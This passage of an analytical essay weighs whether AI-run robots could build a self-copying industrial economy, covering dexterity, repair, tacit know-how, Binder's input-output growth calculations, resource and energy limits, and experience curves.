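Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. Binder goes further and denies that hardware is the bottleneck at all. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think. Crude hardware can do skilled work when a person controls it. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses,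 which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch.

The hook is good evidence that many jobs don't need a human hand, but weaker evidence that no job does, since its user still has a human body to reach, balance and brace with. Binder also argues that production demands dexterity because engineers designed it around people, and that machines needn't work at human workstations. A tool that bolts onto a robot arm, for example, doesn't need fingers to hold it. Lee concedes much of this. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though people might have to redesign the world's machines, for example with bigger knobs.

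So the remaining dispute is mainly about the odd tasks that specialised machines leave to people. For most jobs, Lee expects a specialised robot to be cheaper than a humanoid, with a person bringing it parts and fixing it when it breaks. If robotics progressed rapidly with very few humanoids, he would therefore take that as a sign that people will remain essential. Cotra would count any kind of automation as progress, as long as it took over more and more of the production chain.

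Recent robots offer some support to each side. Binder reports that they can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, which suggests that not every fiddly job needs humanlike touch, though he gives no success rates. But the factory robots described earlier take 35 to 40 seconds to do a loading job that a skilled worker does in about 15. It isn't clear from these times whether the robots' software or their hardware slows them down.

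To find out, a skilled person could operate the same robot remotely. If the job then took 15 seconds, better AI could close the gap with existing hardware. If it still took 35, the robot would need a better body, or the job would need a redesign. Cotra also suggests asking whether anybody could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows. If not, engineers are missing something more basic.

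### Wear and repair

Durability may be a harder problem than dexterity. Lee says a prototype robot costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair within days, while a human body can work for decades. A cut finger heals by itself, and he doubts that ordinary manufacturing can produce anything that does the same. He draws a comparison with flight, where aircraft outperform birds in some ways but nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch.

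Binder's figures give a rough idea of how durable a robot would have to be. If a $30,000 robot replaces a person who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. The robot in Lee's example, whose elbow motor wears out after a week, would do about $5,000 worth of work between failures. It could still be profitable if a new motor cost a few hundred dollars to buy and fit, but not if every failure meant sending the robot back to the factory for an expensive rebuild. If it also worked as slowly as the loading robots, it would do only about $2,000 worth of work between failures and take 14 to 16 weeks to pay for itself.

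Once robots have to repair each other, the cost in their own time matters too. If a robot breaks down after every 168 hours of work and another robot needs 17 hours to fix it, repairs take up about a tenth of all robot work. If each repair takes 168 hours, the robots can do nothing except repair one another. In between, poor reliability slows growth without preventing it. (Spare parts would slow it further.)

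Neither Lee nor Binder cites a measured failure rate for humanoids. Lee argues mostly from experience with simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He isn't sure why, but suspects some combination of reliability, repairs, human maintenance work and thin profit margins. He also recalls that Waymo's self-driving car software handled 99% of cases ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

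These cases are a good reason to distrust demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence against Binder, who describes what happens after AI can do all human cognitive work. An AI at that level could probably handle Waymo's rare cases. It could also diagnose a worn motor, but it would still need a replacement.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Von Neumann's machine comes with a complete description of itself, but real industries lack one because some of the knowledge they depend on exists only in their workers' habits and memories. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

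Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that more capable systems could also use textbooks and experiments to work out what is missing, though they would do the job badly at first. Lee questions how much money automating chip plants would make. He expects that machines already do most of the routine work there, and that the remaining workers are mainly needed when something breaks. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips exceeds what the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC can produce, so anything that helps to build and staff more plants would be worth a lot.

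Some work in automata theory is encouraging. Freitas and Gilbreath describe research by Richard Laing, another member of the lunar team, on machines that copy a second machine by inspecting it, without a description beforehand. But inspecting a chip plant would probably reveal less than inspecting a lathe, because many of the plant's important details are temperatures, timings and responses to past failures.

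Lee's thought experiment also removes the experts before any AI has learned from them. Cotra assumes that AI systems will have spent years doing more and more of the work alongside the experts, and Lee accepts that this could make a difference. The outcome then depends on how much of the experts' knowledge companies capture in time, and how quickly AI can rediscover the rest. Rediscovery would be slower in a chip plant than in software, since each failed experiment uses up materials and time on expensive machines.

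## How fast an economy of machines could copy itself

Suppose engineers solve these problems, so that machines can build, run and repair every part of themselves, and that technology then stops improving. The machines' growth would depend on how much machinery it takes to make more machinery. Existing factories are a good guide to this, because robots could take over the work in them without changes to the furnaces, presses or production methods.

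### Two rough estimates

Davidson and Hadshar tried two quick methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they published to get feedback. One compares what factories are worth with what they produce. According to their figures, which come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022. They added about $2.6 trillion of value, which is what their output was worth minus what they paid for materials, parts and energy. So they needed 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years, to produce as much value as their own buildings and equipment were worth. (The note prints this fraction upside down, and billions instead of trillions, but two years is the right answer for these figures.)

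The stock of equipment would double in less than this payback time if new equipment helped to make more as soon as it was finished. The doubling time would then be 0.69 × 2.1 years, or about 17 months. If 8% of the equipment also wore out each year, the doubling time would be about 21 months, so two years is a reasonable round number.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their estimate of the doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and this and the cost of robot workers slow growth. But automated factories could run day and night, which they expect to outweigh the cost of the robots. They also think that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to about a year or less. Without the better management, it would stay near two years.

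Their other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

A five-month doubling time is too optimistic, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. The factory's owners might recover that cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double in one year, the number of factories would have to double too, and one year's robots would have to cover the whole cost of the new factories, so each robot would have to cover ten times as much of that cost as it does today. With a two-year doubling time, each would have to cover five times as much, but it would have 24 months to earn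 the money instead of five, so its earnings would roughly cover the cost. A five-month doubling time would also require building factories in weeks, when they now take one to two years.

Forethought's note therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries make up part of a robot's cost. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the other, and they expect the first real doublings to take a few years. For comparison, the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years, while the latest doubling of the world's robots took six years.

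### Adding the rest of the supply chain

The manufacturing figures leave out the mines, power stations and construction firms that factories depend on, many of which need more capital for each dollar of output. Binder includes these industries in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, had suggested the capital-to-output method to Davidson and Hadshar, so the similar results aren't independent evidence.

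Binder starts with an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other industry. The steel column, for example, lists the dollar value of the ore, coal, electricity and other inputs used to make a dollar's worth of steel. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and Binder recounts that in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American table covers 2017 and has 402 industries. Binder's calculation uses 398 of them, because each industry has to match a product in the table.

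These recipes list only what producers use up. A steel mill also needs furnaces and cranes that last for years, so Binder adds government tables of the buildings and equipment in each industry. The tables cover about 60 kinds of asset, and he matches each kind to the industry that makes it. Equipment typically wears out or loses value at 10–20% a year, and structures at 2–4%. He also adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, since private factories depend on them too. That brings the total capital stock to about $34 trillion.

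If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, each product has to satisfy

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in use

For all products together, this is

x = Ux + Wx + gCx

where x is the list of outputs, U contains the recipes, W contains the replacement of worn-out capital and C contains the capital each industry needs. In general, only one value of g lets every industry produce a positive amount with nothing left over. This is the von Neumann growth rate, the highest steady rate at which the economy can expand when it reinvests its net output in the best proportions. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying constructor, worked out how to calculate it. In his general version each good can have several recipes, and the economy uses whichever ones allow the fastest growth. Binder's main calculation has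 one recipe per industry.

### A worked example

Consider an economy with two industries, materials and machines.

| To produce $1 a year of | Materials used up | Machinery needed |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $0.40 | $1 |
| Materials | $0.20 | $2 |

A tenth of all machinery wears out each year.

Let m be the yearly output of machines and s the yearly output of materials. All materials go into one industry or the other, so s = 0.4m + 0.2s, which means that s = 0.5m. The machinery in use is m + 2s, or 2m. New machines have to replace the tenth that wears out and also provide growth, so

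m = (g + 0.1) × 2m

This gives g = 0.4 and a doubling time of 0.69 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.7 years. In the machine factories alone, a dollar's worth of machinery produces another dollar's worth each year, which after wear would imply g = 0.9 and a doubling time of nine months. The whole economy grows more slowly because some of its machinery is used to make materials.

Growth also depends on how the machinery is divided between making machines and making materials. Suppose the economy starts with $100 of machinery. If this is split equally, the economy makes $50 of machines a year, of which $10 replace worn-out ones and $40 are growth. If $80 is in machine factories and only $20 in materials, a shortage of materials limits output to $20 of machines a year, and growth drops to $10. Growth is also $10 if the split is reversed, because the machine factories are then too small.

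The American economy makes far too many consumer goods and far too little machinery to grow at the von Neumann rate. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that even after full automation, energy output would take about four years to double for the first time. Growth can settle at the von Neumann rate once the economy makes consumer goods and machinery in the right proportions.

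### Doubling in about a year

The table below converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row includes everything in the rows above it. The middle column assumes that plants run around the clock, as they might in a war, with realistic stops for maintenance. The last column is a theoretical limit with no stops.

| What the calculation includes | Today's operating hours | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week |
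|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Time to build and install capital | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects a fully automated economy to operate somewhere between the last two columns. If it consumed nothing, it would double in 9 to 14 months. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17%, construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%, and metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing would be only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

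Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body, working almost continuously, replaces about four full-time workers, and that a $425,000 server with its share of the data centre replaces about 130. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing people took ten times as much computing, the economy's doubling time would rise from 11 months to 18 at wartime operating hours, and would be 25 months at today's hours. By Binder's own figures, a tenfold increase cuts the growth rate by about two-fifths, though he writes in his later article that it wouldn't change growth significantly. The economy would still grow far faster than any does today.

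The computing figure is the less certain of the two. It comes from an estimate of how much computation would match a human brain, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. By Binder's figures, computing costs about $1,100 a year for each worker replaced. If it took a hundred times as much computation, the cost would be about $110,000, compared with the $70,000 he assumes for the worker, and machines wouldn't take over the work. So his calculation assumes that AI labour will be cheap and doesn't show it.

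**Construction time.** A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything. In the two-industry example, a one-year delay before new machines start work lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 years to 2.5. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Since builders add materials gradually, a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Even with average delays of two years for structures and six months for equipment, Binder gets a doubling time of about 18 months at wartime hours.

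Delays matter more as growth speeds up. If machines could grow at a rate of 2 a year without any delay, a one-year delay would reduce this to 0.85. Making the machines twice as productive would then raise growth only to 1.2. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives each industry its own delay and finds slightly faster growth than with his simpler averages. But he assumes that permits take no time and that every project matches the fastest on record, so his result doesn't show that ordinary delays would be harmless.

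**Consumption.** Binder finds that an economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months, and the goods people received would double at the same pace. The last row of the table uses a standard economic model of saving, in which growth equals

(von Neumann rate − impatience) ÷ η

Here η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. An impatience of 10% a year and an η of 1.5 reproduce his results. At wartime hours, they reduce a von Neumann rate of 0.59 to about 0.32. He expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. This is a good reason to expect some countries to save heavily, but they might also agree not to race, or spend more when they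 feel secure.

American industry might be unusually good at copying itself, so Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Without Ireland and the United Kingdom, where he considers the data misleading, the average doubling time is 1.3 years. Germany is slowest at 1.8 years, and France is among the fastest at about one. The United States figure is 1.3 years on these tables, compared with 1.1 on the detailed ones. The comparison suggests that the result doesn't depend on something peculiar to American industry. It can't reveal errors that affect every country, such as a wrong estimate of what robots cost, because all of these calculations treat labour as free. China, the world's largest manufacturer, is not among the 18.

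### Ore, oil and sunlight

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits first, so miners would then have to dig deeper and process more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder models this by raising the amount of capital that mining needs. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital as today, growth at wartime hours would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year, because metals are a small part of total cost. The same increase for oil and gas would reduce growth to 0.23 a year.

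An economy of machines can keep doubling only while extra machinery still produces extra metal. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. If copper use rose in proportion to the stock of capital, three doublings would need another 5.6 billion tonnes, about as much as geologists think exists in usable deposits, discovered or not. An economy that doubled every year would approach this limit in about three years. Mined ore now averages about 0.5% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms are bound within ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

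Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. It makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and most overhead power lines already use it. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large for the same output. Iron is plentiful enough that an economy ten times as large would need at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. So metals probably wouldn't stop growth, but after a few doublings producers would have to switch to other recipes that engineers already know.

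Oil would run short sooner. Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels remain and that building a second copy of today's capital would use 700 to 1,000 billion. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Natural gas could support an economy closer to ten times today's size, and coal a much larger one, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate, so he also calculates growth for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from other sources. These figures assume wartime working hours, no consumption and no construction delays.

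| Energy source | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 14 months |
| Nuclear power at projected 2030 costs | 17 months |
| Solar power and four hours of batteries, projected 2030 costs | 18 months |
| Solar power and four hours of batteries, 2023 costs | 22 months |

The rows with 2030 costs assume some technical progress, which the calculation otherwise excludes. Four hours of battery storage also wouldn't power a factory through the night. A reader of the series pointed this out, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive.

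In his summary of the growth rate, he allows for all this only mildly, by doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel. That lengthens the doubling time at wartime hours from 11 months to 12, but his separate calculations for solar and nuclear power give 17 to 18 months even at 2030 costs. If the solar economy also had the construction delays he usually assumes, it would double in roughly 1.7 years with everything reinvested, and in a little over three years with half reinvested. For a clean-energy economy that also looked after its people, three years is probably a fairer central estimate than one year, if technology did not improve.

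The Foundation for American Innovation's essay on explosive growth includes the objection that the world doesn't have enough of the kinds of resources now in use to produce 30 times today's GDP, which would take about five doublings. Binder's own estimates for oil and copper support the objection. Resource shortages would limit how long growth with today's methods could last, but they have little bearing on how fast the first few doublings could be. Binder replies that technology would advance before five doublings were complete, because AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings.

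Energy would last longer. Davidson and Hadshar put the sunlight that reaches the Earth at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and calculate that 5% of it could run 10¹⁴ humanoid robots at 100 watts each. That is a billion times as many humanoids as had been built when they wrote, or thirty doublings. But furnaces, mines and factories need energy too, so the limit is closer than this suggests. Five per cent of sunlight is about 500 times the energy people use now, which is enough for about nine doublings of the whole economy.

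### Would the recipes stay the same?

The calculation assumes that robots would work exactly as American industry did in 2017. Binder considers this too cautious, and in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* he examines what producers could do with existing methods. He is most confident about the savings from eliminating offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, which are needed only because people do the work.

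Engineers might also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, so that they could build more of them now. At today's interest rates, it makes sense to pay extra for a machine that lasts thirty years. But if the economy doubled every year, the stock of machines would be a billion times larger by the time that machine wore out, so its last decades of work would hardly matter. It is uncertain how far engineers could take this, and Binder's largest gains depend on rough guesses for each kind of equipment.

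Older production methods could also speed up growth. Binder uses American tables going back to 1947 and finds that the free-labour growth rate has more than halved since then. Over that period, manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also raised the amount of machinery needed per unit of output. If robot labour cost about 8% of today's wages, as he estimates, a mill with many workers and little machinery could again be the better choice.

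He identifies 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare across the decades and, for each one, has a computer choose the cheapest recipe from five different years. With the most reliable comparisons, no human facilities and fast construction, the doubling time is about seven months. Including every comparison and every other saving brings it below five months. His overall range is four to eight months. Each recipe has worked in practice, but nobody has run an economy that combines 1947 steelmaking with modern robots. He also hasn't recalculated the effects of resource depletion for this mixture, and faster growth would reach the limits on oil and copper sooner.

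Fixed recipes can also overstate how fast an economy can grow. Binder's equations assume that doubling every input doubles output, which is Y = AK applied to every industry. Land and ore don't limit output unless he adds the limit separately, as he does for mining. Leontief's success with steel is some evidence that recipes stay stable over five years of ordinary growth, but it is weaker evidence that they would stay stable in an economy where machinery's share of output is sixteen times what it is now.

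### Can dollars stand for steel?

Binder wants to know how much steel and electricity it takes to produce things, but most entries in his tables are in dollars. The calculated growth rate still depends only on relative physical quantities. If the price of steel doubled for everyone, the value of steel output and the value of steel used elsewhere would both double, and the growth rate wouldn't change.

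Dollar figures can misstate how much machinery a country has and how much that machinery produces. Multinational companies report profits in Ireland that they earn with factories elsewhere, so Irish output looks very large for the machinery there. This gives Ireland a doubling time of seven months, which Binder rightly rejects. Depreciation causes a subtler problem. The capital tables record what machines are worth after depreciation, so a half-worn lathe may count as half a lathe, although it might still cut as much metal as a new one. The tables could therefore understate the machinery a new factory needs, which would make the calculated growth too fast.

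Dividing the economy into more industries changes the result only a little. The free-labour rate is 0.54 a year with 45 American industries, 0.57 with the 71 that Binder uses in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and 0.61 with 398. But the 398-industry version is less detailed than it looks, because the figures for total capital cover only about 70 broad groups. The calculation therefore gives a chip plant the same ratio of capital to output as the rest of the electronics industry, even though it needs far more expensive equipment than a plant that assembles circuit boards.

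This weakens Binder's reply to one of the main criticisms of the series. A reader suggested that the most advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, since doubling their production every year with current technology could be very difficult. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the capital needed, and that an economy could compensate for slow construction with a larger chip industry. He conceded that he hadn't studied the question in detail and might be missing a bottleneck hidden within a broader industry. His answer is reasonable for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but less convincing for the years before that, when everyone would be competing for equipment from the few companies able to make it.

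### Possible or likely?

Another reader of the series doubted that an economy could double so quickly while people remained in control, because people would have to want all the extra goods. One reply was that those in control might compete in economic or military arms races, or try to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion, and that neither has a natural limit. The doubter agreed that this could happen but considered it a special case. Binder's own answer is that ordinary demand is also plentiful, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings.

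Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because Binder assumes full automation rather than showing that it will happen. If a few essential tasks still needed people, growth could stall once there weren't enough people to do them. Binder accepts much of this. He argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He says they may be right, but that their prediction is about technology rather than economics.

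## What changes when AI designs each generation of machines

Binder's yearly doubling requires only more machines of the same designs. If AI systems also improve the designs, the growth rate can rise. For example, halving the materials, energy and machine time that go into every new machine would let the same factories make twice as many, and the economy would grow about twice as fast.

To speed up growth much, AI would have to improve the design of nearly every machine. Robots and computing are such a small part of Binder's economy that getting them for free would shorten its doubling time only from 11 months to 10. Most of the gain would have to come from cheaper power stations, buildings, metals and machine tools.

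### Experience curves

Companies tend to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, trace the usual rule to Theodore Wright, who proposed in 1936 that unit cost falls as a power of the total number ever made:

cost = cost of the first unit ÷ N^(1/n)

In this experience curve, N is the number made so far and n is how many times N must double to halve the cost. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of n in Forethought's research note, and the last column below shows them as percentages.

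| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost (n) | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 50% to 7% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 50% to 24% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 29% to 7% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 29% to 13% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

From this they guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

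The estimate for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which gives no raw data, and it can't hold for long. Going from 10,000 humanoids to ten million takes ten doublings. If the cost halved with each doubling, a $100,000 robot would end up at about $100, roughly the price of the metal in it. If the cost halved every three doublings (n = 3), the robot would end up at about $10,000. The figures for the whole economy and for chips come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured how much research each improvement took rather than how many products companies had made. Those figures apply here only if research grows along with the machines, which is plausible when the researchers are machines too.

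The forecast also depends on why costs fell. Under a generalised version of Moore's law, an alternative to Wright's rule, technologies get cheaper by a fixed percentage each year, however many units are made. Nagy and colleagues found that the two rules predict past costs almost equally well, because production tended to grow exponentially while costs fell exponentially. Suppose output of some machine has doubled every three years while its cost has halved every nine. Each halving could be the result of three doublings in output or of nine years passing. If output now starts doubling every year, the cost will halve every three years under Wright's rule, but still every nine under the alternative. The predictions differ much only when production speeds up sharply, as it would in an industrial explosion, so past data give little help in choosing between the rules.

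### Infinite growth in six years

Suppose Wright's rule holds. Let the first doubling take T years, and let the growth rate double after every n doublings. The first n doublings take nT years, the next n take half as long, the next n a quarter as long, and so on:

nT + nT/2 + nT/4 + … = 2nT

The terms shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them add up to no more than 2nT. If T is one year and n is 3, all the doublings happen within six years.

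| Years since the start | Doublings so far | Machines, compared with the start | Time the next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 year |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 months |
| 4.5 | 6 | 64 | 3 months |
| 5.25 | 9 | 512 | 6½ weeks |
| 5.81 | 15 | 33,000 | 11 days |
| 5.99 | 30 | 1 billion | 9 hours |

With n at 1 the limit is two years, and with n at 5 it is ten. If the first doubling takes three years, as it might in a clean-energy economy that consumes half its output, n = 3 gives eighteen years. (If the growth rate rises smoothly rather than jumping after every third doubling, the six years become just under five.)

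An infinite number of machines is impossible, so at least one of the model's assumptions has to fail before the six years are up. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* makes the same point about simple models of AI progress, which also predict infinite growth in a finite time. Six years is therefore a limit on how long the model can hold, not a forecast of when anything will happen, and the model could fail much earlier.

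Energy is one limit on how short the doubling time can get. Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate their experience curves and get a doubling time that falls below one day while the Earth still has room for more robots. That would take roughly thirty doublings, but the sunlight calculated earlier would support only about nine doublings of the whole economy. After nine doublings, the doubling time in the table is six or seven weeks. More efficient machines might allow a few more doublings.

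Delays are another. In the earlier example, a one-year construction delay cut growth from 2 a year to 0.85, which is the value of g that satisfies

g = 2e^(−g)

If those machines were a thousand times as productive, they would double about every six weeks, rather than every three hours as they would without the delay. As long as some minimum delay remains, the number of machines can't become infinite at any date. Better designs would still speed up growth, but by much less than the six-year sum implies, unless AI also found ways to build things faster.

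### When ideas get harder to find

Engineers usually find the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder. AI can make up for this by supplying more researchers, and progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. If each doubling also lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, the next doubling takes 89% as long (1.78 ÷ 2), so progress accelerates. If each doubling instead takes 5.7 times as much research, the next one takes 2.8 times as long, and progress soon becomes very slow.

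Both cases are within the range of current estimates. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate that doubling the cognitive work on AI software produces 1.2 doublings of progress, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The 89% corresponds to 1.2, and the slowdown to 0.4. The paper treats software as one of three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the table below, "room to improve" means how many times effective computing power could grow before reaching physical limits. Effective computing power counts better software as extra computing.

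| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone | Room to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and producing the new chips, many months | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Building chip factories, years | 80% | 10⁵ |

They put the chance of acceleration at about 90% for all three loops together. They call these numbers very rough and leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

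The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many chip factories without any new ideas, so even a small improvement in the robots is enough for acceleration, unless scarce materials become harder to extract. Chip technology also has a good record. Doubling all research on computing hardware has historically produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. But chips take time to replace. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, which suggests it would take around a year to make as many chips of a new design as already exist.

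Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI progress could go. Software progress might not accelerate by itself, in which case AI would improve at roughly its 2020–2024 pace until chip factories start to multiply. Software might improve a thousandfold in a rapid burst, then stall until more chips are available. Or the burst might be a million-fold or more, and produce technology good enough to shorten chip-making delays from the outset.

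Physical industry would probably lag behind in all three. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. They also expect the first robot factories to run on very capable AI, since physical work is harder to automate than research. The factories would then have excellent AI designers while their machinery was still fairly ordinary.

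Harder ideas could stop growth from getting faster, but not the yearly doubling itself, which, as Binder points out, assumes no research.

### Experiments and new factories

Adding researchers speeds up some fields more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years, because AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. According to the paper, the gains would be largest in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller where experiments are slow or expensive, such as in drug development and high-energy physics.

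Much of the work on industrial machinery is slow. To show that a motor lasts a year, engineers have to run it for a year or find a harsher test that wears it out sooner. A million AI researchers could test a million motors at once, but each test would take as long as before. Simulation would help most with materials and mechanisms that engineers understand well, and least with new ones.

A new design may also need a new factory. If designers finish a better robot every three months and a plant takes a year to build, the plant will be four designs behind when it opens. If owners refit existing plants instead, and each refit stops production for a month, introducing one new design a year reduces annual output by a twelfth, and introducing one every three months reduces it by a third. Owners would then have reason to combine small improvements into fewer refits, so the robots they build would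 improve less often than the designs. Software improvements largely avoid this problem because they can be installed on robots already in use.

Fast growth lets new designs spread quickly. In an economy that doubles every year, at least half of all machines are less than a year old, so a new design can make up most of the stock within a year or two without anyone scrapping old machines.

### How fast could machines ever copy themselves?

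Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply. In warm conditions, fruit flies grow from egg to adult in seven days and females lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population can double in a day or so. A rat population takes about six weeks to double. Some bacteria double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar prefer to compare robots to animals with brains, because self-copying machines would have to follow complicated instructions to be useful. They conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

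Flies show that matter can copy itself this quickly. But a laboratory fly eats food that people grew and prepared, much as von Neumann's constructor took finished parts from its reservoir. Rats in a grain store have the same advantage. If the calculation included the crops and the people who tend them, the whole system would double far more slowly.

A reader of Forethought's note suggested duckweed, a floating plant that he said can double in a day or two. Duckweed is a better comparison because it collects its own energy, but it makes only more duckweed. Binder raises the same objection to algae. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or move energy over long distances. Davidson and colleagues, however, note that evolution is unlikely to have found the fastest possible way to copy computing power, so purpose-built machines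 might do this faster than animals.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder bases his own limit on growth on the time a power source takes to generate the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, that time is ten days. Panels that powered the building of more panels could then grow in number by at most a tenth a day, doubling in about a week. Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to build them.

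He then asks how far decades of engineering could shorten this, leaving out nanotechnology. Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to turn ore into metal. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice that minimum, and the ratio has barely changed in decades. Most of the savings must therefore come from using less material.

Binder's solar design is more like plastic sheeting than a conventional panel. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, unrolls across the ground and is held down with steel staples. It lasts one year instead of 25, which is long enough in an economy that doubles every few months. Including batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system generates as much energy as it took to build in 10.4 days.

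The factories that make it need energy too. In a fast-growing economy the average factory is young, so it has made few panels over which to spread the energy that went into building it. For this version of the design, Binder's equation is

1/g = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. The first term is the payback time if factories cost nothing, and the second is the extra time for the factories, which grows with g. The solution is g = 0.054, a doubling time of 13 days. The time needed to process materials and build plants raises this to 16. Across his four designs, with up to twelve days of delay at every link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time is between ten days and a month. This lies between the fly and the rat, although he didn't use either of them.

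The limit for a whole economy is probably slower, because Binder has calculated it only for energy. He thinks mining and smelting wouldn't slow growth much, but vehicles, robots and chips might, since their supply chains are longer and more complicated. Chips look like the hardest case, because a wafer of advanced chips now spends about three months in production, long enough for the solar power system to double five or six times. The solar design would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, between two and three doublings from the world's present 18. Seawater could supply more iodine, but the caesium shortage would probably require a different design.

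Very small machines might multiply faster because small objects are quicker to build. Binder can't rule out an energy doubling time of several days for nanotechnology that did everything locally. If it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, he expects the minimum doubling time to stay at weeks.

### AI that designs its successors

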